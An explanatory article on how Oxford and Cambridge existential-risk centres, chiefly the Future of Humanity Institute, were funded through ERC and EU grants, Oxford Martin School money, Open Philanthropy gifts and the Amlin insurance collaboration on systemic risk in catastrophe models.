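# European Research Council and other academic grants to Oxford and Cambridge existential risk researchers

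## The three centres and how university research is paid for

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. Three university centres in England have studied it or closely related problems: the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), which Cambridge leads with Oxford as a partner. All three were funded by both gifts and academic funding. Their researchers applied to the European Research Council (ERC), the British research councils and private charities, as other academics do, and FHI also worked for an insurance company.

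The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 as a research group in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. It started with enough money for three years and lasted almost nineteen. It had around 40 staff at its peak, just before the pandemic, according to its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024). The faculty froze FHI's fundraising and hiring in 2020, and in late 2023 it announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024. Anders Sandberg, one of Bostrom's first recruits, blames the faculty's bureaucracy. The journalist Tom Ough heard the same from other former staff, but his *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* also quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, once FHI's academic manager, who wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative".

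The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype, founded CSER in 2012. Ó hÉigeartaigh became its first executive director while still working part-time for FHI. Nick Beckstead (2014), in *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014*, recorded that after two years CSER had not yet started its research programmes, and that £60,000 of seed money from Tallinn was covering part of Ó hÉigeartaigh's time, some travel and a few workshops. CFI already had funding when it started in Cambridge in 2016, with Oxford, Imperial College London and the University of California, Berkeley as partners. The Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research, gave £10 million for it, as the Oxford Martin School announced in *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015).

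### Five kinds of research money

Sandberg writes that academic funders like research that already has prestige, a track record, a clear target and a home in one discipline. FHI had none of these at the start, so the source of its money mattered a good deal. Funding sources differ in who picks the topic, what the researcher owes in return, which costs the funder allows, and who pays the overheads (the buildings, libraries, payroll offices and other services that a university supplies to every project).

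To win a peer-reviewed public grant, a researcher writes a proposal, which a panel of other scholars judges against competing proposals. The European Research Council (ERC), the European Union's body for funding individual researchers, lets applicants choose their topic. According to its *Information for Applicants to the Advanced Grant 2025 Call* (2025), it has "no predetermined priorities" and accepts proposals in any field. Its Advanced Grant, for established research leaders, can reach €2.5 million over five years, with up to €1 million more where the applicant can justify it, according to the *ERC Work Programme 2027* (2026). CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, lists the same €2.5 million ceiling for the 2015 call, which is from the same period as Bostrom's own ERC grant.

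A named principal investigator leads the project, must spend at least 30% of their working time on it, and may ask to move the grant to another university. A panel first reads a five-page outline and the applicant's record, and keeps at most 44 proposals. It then reads the full proposals and interviews the applicants. Excellence is the sole criterion, so a project on human extinction gets no extra credit for the size of the danger, except to the extent that the panel finds the scientific question important. The University of Oxford reported in *Fourteen Oxford academics awarded major European Research Council Advanced Grants* that 9.6% of the 3,329 proposals won funding in the round that ended in June 2026. That is about 320 grants across Europe and all disciplines.

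A grant winner must carry out the research and make the resulting publications open access, but does not have to submit a plan for publicising the results. The ERC covers overheads by adding a flat 25% to the project's direct costs, excluding subcontracting and a few other items. The largest grants therefore include about €2 million for the research and €500,000 for the host university. The ERC now pays Advanced Grants as a lump sum based on an estimate of the real costs.

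The British research councils are also public bodies that choose by peer review, but they handle overheads quite differently. Some of their calls leave the topic open and others set a theme. In either case the university must work out the full economic cost of the project, which has three parts. UKRI's *How to include costs in your application* defines them (UKRI, or UK Research and Innovation, is the body that now groups the councils):

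- Directly incurred costs are those that invoices, timesheets or the payroll can prove, such as a new researcher's salary or a train fare.
- Directly allocated costs are estimates of the project's share of things the university already has, including the time of permanent staff and the upkeep of buildings.
- Indirect costs are the project's share of central services such as finance, personnel and the library.

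The council then pays a percentage of the total, usually 80% according to UKRI's current guidance, updated in May 2026. The handbook of Research Councils UK, the councils' earlier umbrella body, already set this rate for most cost headings. If a project's full cost is £100,000, the council pays £80,000 and the university must cover the other £20,000. The applicant does not have to justify the charges for buildings and central services, but the grant does not cover some ordinary expenses, including basic computers and a reserve for contingencies.

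Private charities such as the Leverhulme Trust run competitions too. The Trust lets applicants for its large research centres choose their own topic. The scheme pays £1 million a year for ten years and accepts only one application from each institution, according to the University of Oxford's *Leverhulme Research Centres*. Groups at the same university must therefore compete with each other first. In its guidance on project grants, the Trust rules out, broadly, research that aims to influence current policy, along with advocacy, networking and capacity building. A centre that hopes to influence government policy on catastrophic risk has to find other money for that work.

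The Trust's project grants pay for research staff who work directly on the project and for associated costs. They generally do not pay the lead investigator's own salary, only the cost of a substitute teacher, according to the University of Oxford's *How do I know what costs I can ask for* (2014). Leeds Trinity University's costing policy warns staff that many charities, unlike research councils, pay only direct costs, so the host has to cover the overheads. Winning a prestigious award can therefore cost a university money. The University of Glasgow's *Leverhulme Research Centres Briefing* (2026) warns bidders that a centre requires significant contributions in kind and can leave the departments involved out of pocket.

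An industry contract usually starts from the company's problem. The reinsurer Amlin came to FHI with a question about insurers' models for estimating catastrophe losses, and Ough notes that Amlin's funding obliged FHI to do insurance-related research. The company and the university negotiate the price, outputs and overheads of such work, as there is no public tariff. FHI wrote progress reports for its institutional funders, and Ó hÉigeartaigh told Beckstead that these funders had asked FHI not to keep the reports online.

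Universities also fund their own researchers. At Oxford the important case is the Oxford Martin School, originally the James Martin 21st Century School, which supports research programmes across the university. In one competition it chose 19 projects from over 35 applications, according to the James Martin 21st Century School's *Special edition summer newsletter 2010* (2010). FHI had joined earlier, as one of the School's first programmes. It had a broad task, to look out for long-term and overarching issues, and Bostrom's group chose its own questions within it. Sandberg recalls that the School's director, Ian Goldin, did expect an answer to "so what?", meaning some account of how the research could change the world. An award of this kind can pay for a whole programme, including its director, and overheads are handled through internal accounting because the funder and host are the same institution.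 The awards are temporary, however, and in *Ideas into action* the Oxford Martin School calls itself a "kickstarter" whose programmes should mature into independently funded institutes.

Gifts are the remaining source of money. A donor may restrict a gift to a stated purpose. Alexander Tamas, for example, paid for the fellowship of one FHI researcher, Daniel Dewey. A centre may spend unrestricted gifts as it sees fit, including on things that no grant scheme would cover. Donors seldom ask for peer review or a fixed list of outputs. But a gift to a university centre is still university money, so FHI had to keep its salaries within Oxford's pay structure however generous the donor. Sandberg also describes one small grant that took 308 emails to reach FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it.

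### What one researcher cost

Beckstead's 2014 notes show how these rules affected the cost of employing one researcher. Ó hÉigeartaigh estimated that a researcher cost FHI about £55,000 a year for salary, national insurance, pension, office rent and bare essentials. Oxford's charges included £8,000 for the use of its infrastructure. Travel, conferences, workshops and a share of the supporting administrators and supervisors raised the total to about £77,000, or 40% more. FHI expected each researcher to publish around four papers a year and do some work with policymakers and the press.

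The researcher may have received only a little over half of the larger sum, £55,000, as pay. The advertised salary for a *James Martin Postdoctoral Research Fellowship* at FHI, from the same programme though perhaps not the same year, was between £29,249 and £39,257. That would leave about £16,000 to £26,000 for pension, tax, rent and the university's charge.

Both men worked for FHI, and Beckstead wanted to find out how much more money it could use, so the estimates deserve a check. FHI then employed nine researchers, two project managers and an administrator on an annual budget of about £700,000. Nine times £77,000 is £693,000, so the estimates are roughly consistent with that budget.

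A post funded by a research council cost even more, because full economic costing was compulsory and made a researcher-year "considerably more expensive", in Beckstead's words. He gives no figure. FHI could usually get full costing waived for posts funded by donors, so a year of research that cost a donor £77,000 would have cost a council more. The university spent just as much on buildings and payroll administration in either case, so by waiving the charge Oxford was in effect adding its own contribution to the gift.

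### FHI's income from 2005 to 2016

In a footnote to the final report, Sandberg lists the funding FHI received in its first decade or so. The shares in the table are calculated from his amounts.

| Source | Years | Amount | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin School, founding grant and extensions | 2006–2012 | £1.3 million | 31% |
| Oxford Martin School, future technology programme | 2012–2014 | £1.2 million | 29% |
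| Amlin | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million | 22% |
| Private donors | before 2016 | £0.76 million | 18% |
| Total | | £4.16 million | 100% |

Sandberg gives the split as 60% from the Martin School, 20% from Amlin and 20% from private donors, which matches the amounts when their shares are rounded to the nearest 10%. He also mentions £225,000 that a private donor added to the technology programme, but it is unclear whether the £760,000 includes it. If it does not, the donors' share rises to about 22% and the School's falls to 57%.

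The larger problem is that Sandberg's three-way split leaves out several grants. By his own account, European Union money funded FHI's first major project, a study of human enhancement between 2006 and 2008, and the ERC later awarded Bostrom's group €2 million. The split also omits the $1.8 million in grants that FHI researchers won in 2015 from the Future of Life Institute, an American charity. The percentages cover only three sources of income, so they don't measure how much of FHI's money came from grants that outside reviewers had judged. The big gifts from Open Philanthropy, the American grantmaker that became FHI's largest funder, came later, in 2017 and 2018.

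The largest share of FHI's income, £2.5 million from the School, can be classified by its origin or by the terms attached to it. James Martin, an information technology entrepreneur, gave Oxford £60 million ($100 million) in June 2005 to set up the School, according to *Oxford tackles the future* (*Physics Today*, 2005), though Ough puts the gift at over £70 million. In 2009 Martin pledged another $50 million on condition that others matched it, and 30 donors did, according to the Oxford Martin School. FHI thus received money that came originally from a private donor, but received it from a university body on academic terms. If the School's £2.5 million is classified by origin, 78% of the income in the table was philanthropic and the rest came from an insurer, but most of the same income was academic or industrial if classified by the terms attached.

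FHI used the second way of counting in 2014. Ó hÉigeartaigh told Beckstead that over 80% of its budget came from "industry and academic funders" through two large projects, one ending in August 2015 and the other in April 2016. The projects are not named in the notes. The second was very probably the Amlin collaboration, which ran until 2016. The first appears to be the Martin School's technology programme. *The Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology* dates the School's grant for it from 2011 to 2015, a slightly longer period than Sandberg gives. The sums also fit. The School's £1.2 million over four years is £300,000 a year, and Amlin's £0.9 million over about three years is roughly the same. Together they make up some 86% of a £700,000 budget.

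The project that was to end in August 2015 paid Bostrom's salary as well as FHI's conferences, visitors and website, and in April 2014 the institute had no funding to replace it. It remains an inference that this was the Martin School's project, but if it was, the "academic" money on which FHI's core depended came indirectly from James Martin's philanthropy.

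## European Union grants at Oxford

European Union grants funded FHI's first major project and, almost ten years later, a five-year programme led by Bostrom. The earlier grant was for a predetermined topic, while Bostrom chose the topic of the later one.

### ENHANCE, 2006 to 2008

ENHANCE was a study of the ethics of human enhancement, the use of biotechnology to improve healthy people rather than treat sick ones. Sandberg's blog post *Enhancement Project Website* (2006) lists its four parts as cognitive enhancement, life extension, mood and physical performance. Sandberg worked on cognition, the Oxford group's task, which FHI shared with the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics in the same office building.

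Ruud ter Meulen of Bristol University coordinated the project. The other partners were probably in Maastricht, Milan and Stockholm. Stockholm Bioethics Centre's *Enhancing Physical Capacities* (2007), the programme of a March 2007 workshop, lists researchers from those cities alongside Bostrom, Sandberg and ter Meulen, but doesn't name ENHANCE. Sandberg's account of FHI's funding doesn't give the amount of the grant.

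According to CORDIS, the project responded to a European Commission call on science and society whose work programme listed research to enhance "human mental and physical capacities" as a topic. The partners promised workshops, a conference, academic and popular articles, and a website. For Oxford, Sandberg (2007) wrote reports that defined enhancement and reviewed the technologies and the ethical questions. Most chapters of a later book, *Enhancing Human Capacities*, came out of the project, according to the bookseller Schweitzer Online.

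The Commission accepted partners with unusual opinions. *Human Enhancement*, a 2009 study for the European Parliament, noted that the team included leading transhumanists, who want to use technology to exceed present human limits. It cited Bostrom and Sandberg's work as an example.

Sandberg recalls that FHI tried to produce the necessary "deliverables" while keeping some time for the questions it cared about. It had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and they did some of their work "just to pay the bills". Between November 2005 and July 2007, FHI produced 40 journal papers and 43 other articles and chapters. Sandberg concedes that a fair amount of this research may have been done to fulfil grants.

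Bostrom made the same complaint on the internet forum LessWrong, in the comments on *Safety culture and the marginal effect of a dollar*. He wrote that because FHI lacked unrestricted private money, it had to "chase academic funding pots" and do some work less relevant to the problems it thought important. The comment very probably dates from 2011, since another commenter mentions a workshop at AGI-11, that year's conference on artificial general intelligence.

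Bostrom had a reason to blame the grants for FHI's less relevant work, because he was writing for potential donors and worried that they would hold that work against FHI. But ENHANCE fits his description. Sandberg writes that by 2010 the likely impact of enhancement over the coming years looked minor compared with catastrophic risks and artificial intelligence, and FHI's focus moved elsewhere.

### The Advanced Grant

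On 3 June 2015 the European Research Council (ERC) named the 34 researchers in the social sciences and humanities who had won Advanced Grants in its 2014 call. Its *ERC Advanced Grants 2014 results* (2015) lists Bostrom's project as "Uncertainty and Precaution: Environmental Decisions Involving Catastrophic Threats" (UnPrEDICT). The project's grant number was 669751.

The Oxford Martin School's *€2 million for research into decisions on catastrophic threats* (August 2015) gives the project's title with "Ethical Decisions" in place of "Environmental Decisions". The ERC and CORDIS use the official wording, "Environmental", but Oxford's version describes the project better, as most of it had little to do with the environment. Bostrom may have chosen "Environmental" to suit the review panel, though this is only a guess. He won through panel SH3, whose other two winners studied walking and cycling,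 and the demography of families, while the philosophers Nancy Cartwright and Seumas Miller won through SH5.

The exact sum was €2,066,976 and covered the whole cost of the project. The figure comes from Opendata, web and dolomites' *Uncertainty and Precaution*, a page on a private website that copies the European Union's open data. The page lists the project as running from 1 October 2015 to 30 September 2020. But the last reporting period in CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 4* ends on 31 March 2021, so the project appears to have been extended by six months.

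### What Bostrom proposed

In one common form, the precautionary principle says that people should not do something that might cause grave harm until scientists better understand the danger. Bostrom wanted to supplement or replace this principle, and the CORDIS summary of the proposal lists two reasons.

One problem with waiting for more evidence about a risk is that gathering it may itself be dangerous. In gain-of-function research, virologists give a pathogen new abilities to study it. A laboratory might have to create a strain of bird flu that spreads between people to learn whether one could, and that strain could escape. The advice to wait then defeats itself, because someone has to take the risk to gather the evidence. Experiments in geoengineering, or deliberate intervention in the climate, raise the same difficulty.

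Bostrom's other reason was that the principle ignores moral uncertainty, which is doubt about what is right or valuable rather than about the facts. He argued that many decisions depend more on our obligations to future generations, the intrinsic value of nature or the choice of a discount rate than on the remaining scientific questions. Experiments cannot settle which discount rate is right. At 1% a year, a harm 100 years from now counts for about 37% of the same harm today, but at 5% it counts for less than 0.8%.

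The team planned to begin with moral uncertainty, combining existing philosophical work on it with voting theory, the study of how to turn many rankings into one decision. Roughly, a person unsure which moral theory is true can treat the theories as voters. The person ranks the options under each theory, weights the theories by how plausible they seem, and uses a voting rule to select an option. A rule that uses only rankings needs no common unit for comparing, for example, the loss of a species with the loss of a human life. The team also planned to find out which moral parameters make the largest practical difference.

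The next step was to join these methods to others that deal with ignorance of the facts. The proposal gave three examples:

- Information hazards are harms that can follow from spreading true information, such as instructions for making a pathogen.
- Anthropic shadow is a bias in the historical record. Nobody survives to observe a catastrophe that kills everyone, so people who estimate such risks from their own past will tend to set them too low.
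- Model uncertainty is the chance that a risk estimate rests on a mistake. Suppose a physicist calculates a danger at one in a billion, but there is one chance in a thousand that the calculation is wrong. The possible error then matters far more than the calculated figure.

The team planned to develop a single framework for both kinds of uncertainty and derive "mid-level principles" from it, which are more specific than a moral theory but apply to more than one case. It would do this through three case studies: geoengineering, dual-use biotechnology (research that can serve both medicine and weapons), and automation and machine intelligence.

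### What the project produced

The project kept its general aims but replaced one of its cases, geoengineering, with information hazards. The table compares the project's plans with its last periodic report and with the 14 publications in CORDIS's *Uncertainty and Precaution*. Some of the plans appear only in that report. The table classifies the publications by their titles and CORDIS's short descriptions.

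| Plan | What CORDIS records |
|---|---|
| Methods for moral uncertainty, using voting theory | Two related papers, on policy for superintelligent AI and on moral enhancement; no title mentions voting |
| A framework for moral and factual uncertainty together | Still a plan in the last report; not among the publications |
| Case study of geoengineering | Dropped in favour of information hazards |
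| Case study of dual-use biotechnology | Three papers on biological risks and risky research |
| Case study of automation and machine intelligence | Five papers and reports, including the one on superintelligent AI policy, and a workshop |
| Agent-based model of decisions about new technology | Still a plan in the last report; not among the publications |
| Conference on information hazards | Still a plan in the last report; not among the publications |

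The agent-based model was to simulate many decision-makers on a computer, so the team could test how different rules, including versions of the precautionary principle, affect society's welfare.

The last periodic report is weak evidence about how the project ended. It covers the year to March 2021, but it describes a mid-2020 workshop as a future event and calls a 2019 paper "forthcoming". Much of the text evidently predates the reporting period, so the team may have held the conference or built the model later. But no listed publication has a title that matches the framework or the model, and the framework was the main thing Bostrom had promised.

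The best-known paper is Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, published in *Global Policy* in 2019 and filed on FHI's website under "Unpredict-Publication". Bostrom argues that there may be some level of technology at which civilisation is almost certain to suffer devastation unless it becomes much better at preventive policing and global governance. The paper is close to the subject of the grant because it concerns dangers that nobody can assess before the technology exists, but it does not provide a procedure for making decisions.

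Other publications have less to do with the plan. Eric Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* describes advanced AI as a collection of services rather than a single agent. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI companies promise in advance to share extremely large profits. Opendata, web and dolomites preserves an earlier version of the list, with entries from April 2020, that also includes a paper about why humanity has seen no sign of aliens. The current list omits that paper and one other and includes three new ones. FHI seems to have had some freedom to decide which of its papers belonged to the project.

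The ERC probably did not pay for all the work on the list. Piers Millett co-wrote one of the biotechnology papers, and Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017) shows that this private funder had supported his appointment at FHI. Open Philanthropy also paid for part of FHI's Governance of AI Program, to which four of *The Windfall Clause*'s six authors belonged. The papers may well have drawn on money from both funders.

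Bostrom's 2011 complaint is hard to apply to UnPrEDICT, because the ERC let him choose the subject and most of the publications deal with extinction, biological risks and AI, which FHI wanted to study anyway. But getting the grant meant writing a proposal around a decision framework that, judging by the publications, was never produced.

### The 2017 gift from Open Philanthropy

In March 2017, about eighteen months into the ERC project, Open Philanthropy recommended a gift of £1,620,452 ($1,995,425) to FHI for general support. The ERC grant was similar in size, worth about £1.5 million at the mid-2015 exchange rate (roughly €1.40 to the pound) and about £1.8 million at the 2017 rate (roughly €1.15).

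The ERC grant averaged about €413,000 a year over five years, or £295,000 to £360,000 at the same exchange rates. Open Philanthropy put FHI's annual income and spending at around £1 million, so the ERC supplied roughly a third of the budget. If the flat 25% for overheads applied to all direct costs, a fifth of the grant went to the university, leaving about €331,000 a year for research.

The UnPrEDICT grant probably paid some of Bostrom's salary. The project that had been paying it was due to end in August 2015, and UnPrEDICT began that October. Open Philanthropy also said in 2017 that Bostrom's own work already had funding.

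FHI planned to put £1 million of the gift into unrestricted reserves, raising them from about £327,000 to £1.327 million, and to spend the remaining £620,000 or so on new junior staff. The ERC grant could not have built up reserves this way, because a research grant has to pay for its project. Most of FHI's income came from academic grants, which Open Philanthropy called "lumpy and hard to predict", and a centre that depends on such grants can find it hard to save. With more than a year's spending in reserve, FHI could offer someone a job before it knew the result of a grant application, or keep a researcher on between grants.

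Open Philanthropy also chose its grantees differently from the ERC. Nick Beckstead, who had worked at FHI, investigated the gift. The published case for the gift was still fairly critical of FHI. Open Philanthropy thought that FHI's junior researchers lacked supervision and that much of the institute's most important work came from Bostrom alone. Since Bostrom already had funding, more money might bring much less than a proportional return.

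### The 2018 gift and the hiring freeze

In July 2018 Open Philanthropy recommended far larger awards of up to £13,428,434 over three years, or almost £4.5 million a year, more than four times FHI's budget of the previous year. The university put the maximum at £13.3 million when it announced the gift in October, and Open Philanthropy updated the amount several times afterwards. The gift was the largest donation in the Faculty of Philosophy's history, according to the Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018).

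The 2018 awards had stated purposes, so Sandberg's description of the foundation's funding as "generous and unrestricted" fits the 2017 gift better. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute*, the largest parts were for a training programme under the FHI researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt and for attracting and keeping staff in biosecurity and AI governance. The university added that up to eight graduate students would receive scholarships. Only £6 million was firmly committed when the awards were announced, and most of the rest depended on FHI's success in hiring.

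That condition gave the faculty considerable influence over the gift, since FHI could not hire without the faculty. Sandberg writes that a large part of the money remained unspent, first because the faculty had limited administrative capacity for hiring and later because it froze hiring and fundraising from 2020. He does not give the unspent amount. By its last update in January 2021, Open Philanthropy had committed $12,250,810, roughly £9 million to £10 million at the exchange rates of those years, or about 70% of the maximum. Sandberg may be counting some of the uncommitted 30% as unspent, but he could also mean money that had already reached Oxford.

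The gift paid for a great deal before the freeze. In 2018, FHI launched its doctoral scholarships and its Research Scholars Programme, which gave early-career researchers two years at the institute. But the gift did not exempt FHI from the university's rules, so the faculty still had to approve and administer each post. An ERC grant would have met the same obstacle, because it too pays mainly for university employees.

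FHI and its donor found some ways around the problem. Open Philanthropy gave $400,000 for FHI's administrative and operating costs through an outside charity, Effective Ventures Foundation UK. In 2021 it also recommended $3,121,861 through the university for the early-career programmes, which suggests that the fundraising freeze had exceptions or that the parties had agreed on the money earlier. The Governance of AI Program, by then FHI's largest team and one of the main purposes of the 2018 gift, left Oxford the same year and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. Sandberg says it left to escape the faculty's restrictions.

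## The Amlin research collaboration, 2013 to 2016

Between 2013 and 2016 the reinsurer Amlin paid FHI £0.9 million to study the dangers of insurers' reliance on computer models. As far as Sandberg knows, it was the first industry collaboration in the history of Oxford's philosophy department. FHI already had some contact with the industry through its research associate Peter Taylor, who had started the Lighthill Risk Network to bring scientific expertise to insurers. But Amlin brought the problem to FHI. Banks had relied on the same models of mortgage risk before the 2008 financial crisis, and Amlin wanted to know whether insurers had a similar weakness.

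The Oxford Martin School announced the project on 30 May 2013, in *FHI & Amlin join forces to understand systemic risk*. Amlin would pay for three full-time researchers and a project leader for three years, under Bostrom's direction. The £300,000 a year was about enough for this. At FHI's full cost of £77,000 each, three researchers would cost £231,000, leaving £69,000 for the project leader.

Later notices give later starting dates. Amlin used the first conference, held in Oxford on 11 and 12 February 2014, to announce that it had commissioned the research (Amlin 2014). *Assessing the dangers inherent in systemic risk modelling*, which the School published on 21 November 2014, described a London briefing as the project's launch. But the contract was already paying for staff in 2013, so these were probably public launches of work that had begun earlier. Amlin and FHI published their main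 product, a white paper, on 4 November 2015.

### How a shared model spreads an error

A catastrophe model is software that estimates how often a disaster such as a hurricane will strike and how much the damage will cost. Insurers use the estimates to set prices and decide how much money to hold for claims. Because the models are expensive to build, most insurers license them from a few specialist companies.

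Suppose four insurers each have £100 million to pay claims and face four kinds of disaster: hurricanes, earthquakes, floods and winter storms. Every available model predicts claims correctly for three of these, but for the fourth it predicts £80 million per insurer when the true figure is £150 million. Each disaster strikes once, some years apart.

If all four insurers use the model that is wrong about hurricanes, they survive the other three disasters, but the hurricane bankrupts all of them at once. If each insurer uses a different model, each disaster bankrupts one company. Four insurers fail in either case, but in the second they fail years apart, so the surviving companies can take over the customers and new insurers have time to enter the market.

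The example assumes that the models' errors are unrelated, but real models' errors are often related. Models fitted to the same historical records tend to share mistakes and can also omit the same risks. In 2011, floods in Thailand hit many factories that supplied the world's computer industry. Catastrophe models did not cover losses to customers whose suppliers shut down. Lloyd's of London estimated its liability for the floods at £1.4 billion.

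### The white paper and its scorecard

Thirty people contributed to the Systemic Risk of Modelling Working Party's *Systemic Risk of Modelling in Insurance*. All were volunteers, according to the School's *Landmark white paper published on systemic risk in insurance models* (2015). Eleven worked in general insurance, including three at Amlin, and six came from Oxford, though Bostrom was not among them. Five worked for companies that sell models, the suppliers whose dominance worried Amlin. The others included brokers and a Bank of England official.

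The working party defined systemic risk as risk that comes from the way the parts of a system interact, rather than from faults in the parts. It sorted the sources into three groups:

- Modelling risks come from poor data, a faulty model or careless use of a sound one. If every company fills a gap in its data in the same way, they all make the same error.
- Organisational risks come from regulation, competition, the market for models and companies' internal pressures. Under Solvency II, the European Union's insurance rules, insurers can use their own models to set their capital requirements if the regulator approves. The working party feared that regulators would mostly scrutinise the models that did not fit their expectations.
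- Behavioural risks come from the people who use the models. Underwriters, who decide which risks to insure and at what price, may lose the ability to judge a risk unaided, as pilots lose skill by relying on an autopilot. People also check surprising results harder than expected ones, so errors that confirm common beliefs survive.

Sandberg gave the trade journalist Adrian Leonard an example of uneven checking. As Leonard (2015) reports in *Blind Faith*, the German weather service gave too little warning of the storm Lothar in 1999, partly because its system had discarded extreme sensor readings as errors.

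Some of this was close to FHI's own research. The working party pointed out that the modelled chance of a nuclear meltdown was around one in a million per year, whereas three major accidents in 15,000 reactor-years suggest two in 10,000. It cited a 2010 paper on model uncertainty by Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg, which Bostrom also included in his ERC proposal.

The scorecard combines ten factors into a score from 0 to 100, where 100 is the worst. A company rates itself from 0 to 5 on each factor, multiplies each rating by the factor's weight, adds up the results and divides by 5. The working party had little data on past failures from which to calculate the weights, so it combined repeated rounds of expert questionnaires, a simulation by FHI and a pilot experiment with underwriters. The table shows its worked example, a fictional company in two successive years.

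| Factor | What the company estimates | Weight | Rating, year 0 | Rating, year 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data sources | Share of data from reliable first-hand sources | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Data granularity | Share of data without the detail the model expects | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| Model diversity | How evenly its results depend on different models | 14 | 3 | 3 |
| Model shopping | Share of model choices made on scientific merit and fitness for purpose | 9 | 3 | 2 |
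| Model market | Share of models with fewer than three suppliers | 11 | 5 | 3 |
| Autopilot | Share of model reports that come too often for review | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Asymmetric error checking | Chance that someone carefully checks a normal-looking decision | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Control of modelling | Share of the process under documented controls | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Risk diversification | How evenly its business is spread over different risks | 14 | 3 | 4 |
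| Market competition | Share of business where prices can fall over 30% below the technical price | 14 | 3 | 3 |
| Final score | | 100 | 61.6 | 57.8 |

The ratings for model diversity and risk diversification use normalised entropy, a measure of how evenly a total is spread. If x₁ to xₙ are the shares of the results that depend on each of n models, the entropy is −(x₁ ln x₁ + … + xₙ ln xₙ) ÷ ln n. It equals 1 if all the models count equally and 0 if one model determines all the results. The fictional company uses three models, one of which has five times the influence of each of the others. The shares are therefore 1/7, 1/7 and 5/7, and the entropy is 0.72, which gives a rating of 3.

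The company's score improves by 3.8 points, but new suppliers in the model market alone improve it by 4.4. Without them, the score would have worsened, rising to 62.2. A company can therefore look safer because its market has changed, even while its own risks become more concentrated.

The working party advised against using the scorecard to regulate or compare companies, because they would learn to game it. But Amlin's chief underwriting officer, Simon Beale, wrote in the foreword that firms and regulators could use the scorecard to monitor and manage systemic risk, and Amlin (2015) repeated this in its press release. Sandberg (2015), in *All models are wrong, some are useful*, thought the score mattered less than the self-examination needed to produce it.

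The paper also advises insurers to test themselves against disaster scenarios that do not depend on a model, and to train staff for model failure as airlines train pilots for manual landings. It recommends that they check a random sample of decisions, including ones that look normal, and have people write down their views before a meeting so that the first speaker does not sway the rest. The working party wanted the whole industry to rehearse the discovery of a serious flaw in a major model, and asked regulators to tolerate justified differences between insurers' estimates.

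### What followed

Sandberg's pilot experiment gave a more reassuring picture of underwriters than the white paper did. He asked them to estimate losses with and without a model's output, with and without market prices, and in either five minutes or an hour. MS Amlin, as Amlin was by then called, reported that the underwriters relied on the models less than it had feared and tended to ignore the market price. When they had enough evidence, they also mostly avoided anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number they saw. But MS Amlin doesn't say how many underwriters took part in the pilot.

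The research then passed to the Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET) at Oxford. Doyne Farmer of INET had spoken at the 2014 conference. MS Amlin fully funded the study in *A simulation of the insurance industry* (Heinrich, Sabuco and Farmer, 2019), which simulated a market of insurers and reinsurers that used one, two, three or four catastrophe models. All the models were equally accurate, but each underestimated the damage in a different region. The researchers ran the simulation 400 times for each number of models, with the same series of catastrophes.

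With one model, there were 4,212 events in which more than a tenth of the companies failed. With four models, there were 1,561, or 63% fewer. The companies' margin of safety made an even larger difference. When the researchers halved it, the market with four models had 10,323 such events, more than twice as many as the market with one model and the full margin. Heinrich and colleagues call the simulation an "entirely hypothetical world" and had not calibrated it to data from real insurance markets.

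Meanwhile, the real market was becoming less diverse, at least in Bermuda. Heinrich and colleagues cite surveys by the island's regulator in which the share of insurers and reinsurers using only one supplier's model rose from 39% in 2011 to 59% in 2017. The share using three suppliers fell from 21% to zero.

There is little sign that anyone adopted the scorecard. In *Computer models*, MS Amlin called the white paper "widely-read" but named no insurer or regulator that used its scoring system. For *Regulators should encourage cat model diversity, says Oxford University study*, Christopher Cundy asked regulators what they were doing about the problem. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority told him that it used stress tests, which included models from outside the dominant companies, to check whether insurers relied too heavily on one supplier. This resembles the working party's advice, but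 Cundy mentions neither the white paper nor the scorecard. Companies may have used the scorecard privately, as the working party intended.

### Why FHI took the contract

The contract came up in *Donating to MIRI vs FHI vs CEA vs CFAR*, a LessWrong discussion from late 2013. One donor had chosen FHI over the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American AI safety group, because FHI had to work with an insurance company "to stay afloat". Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that this was partly true. A grant had ended and FHI had failed to win a follow-on, so it depended heavily on the insurance work to keep key researchers and core staff. He didn't name the grant, but the Martin School's founding grant and its extensions had run out in 2012.

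He also had reasons for wanting the contract. Other existential risk groups had no access to this kind of money, so FHI was not competing with them for it, as it might have been for a donation. He expected good research on a mainstream risk to give FHI academic credibility, which would help its more speculative work, and to introduce that work to influential new audiences. The industry money also paid for an administrator, who was also Bostrom's personal assistant, and a general project manager.

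Ó hÉigeartaigh conceded that the contract diverted some staff time from existential risk to insurance, but argued that it still substantially increased FHI's total output on existential risk. FHI might also be able to move people back to that work full-time as the project developed.

His argument is convincing for researchers who would otherwise have had to leave, since FHI was better off with part of their time than none. It is weaker for those FHI could have paid from a less restrictive source. The restrictions also varied between researchers. In April 2014 he told Beckstead that Bostrom and Daniel Dewey could work almost entirely on what they thought most important, while funders placed "fairly substantial constraints" on the others.

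Ó hÉigeartaigh had hoped that success would bring FHI much more money for this kind of research, but when Amlin paid for further research on shared models, the work went to INET. Sandberg did hold a research fellowship from another insurer, AXA, according to the biography printed with his 2015 article, though it may have been unrelated to the Amlin work.

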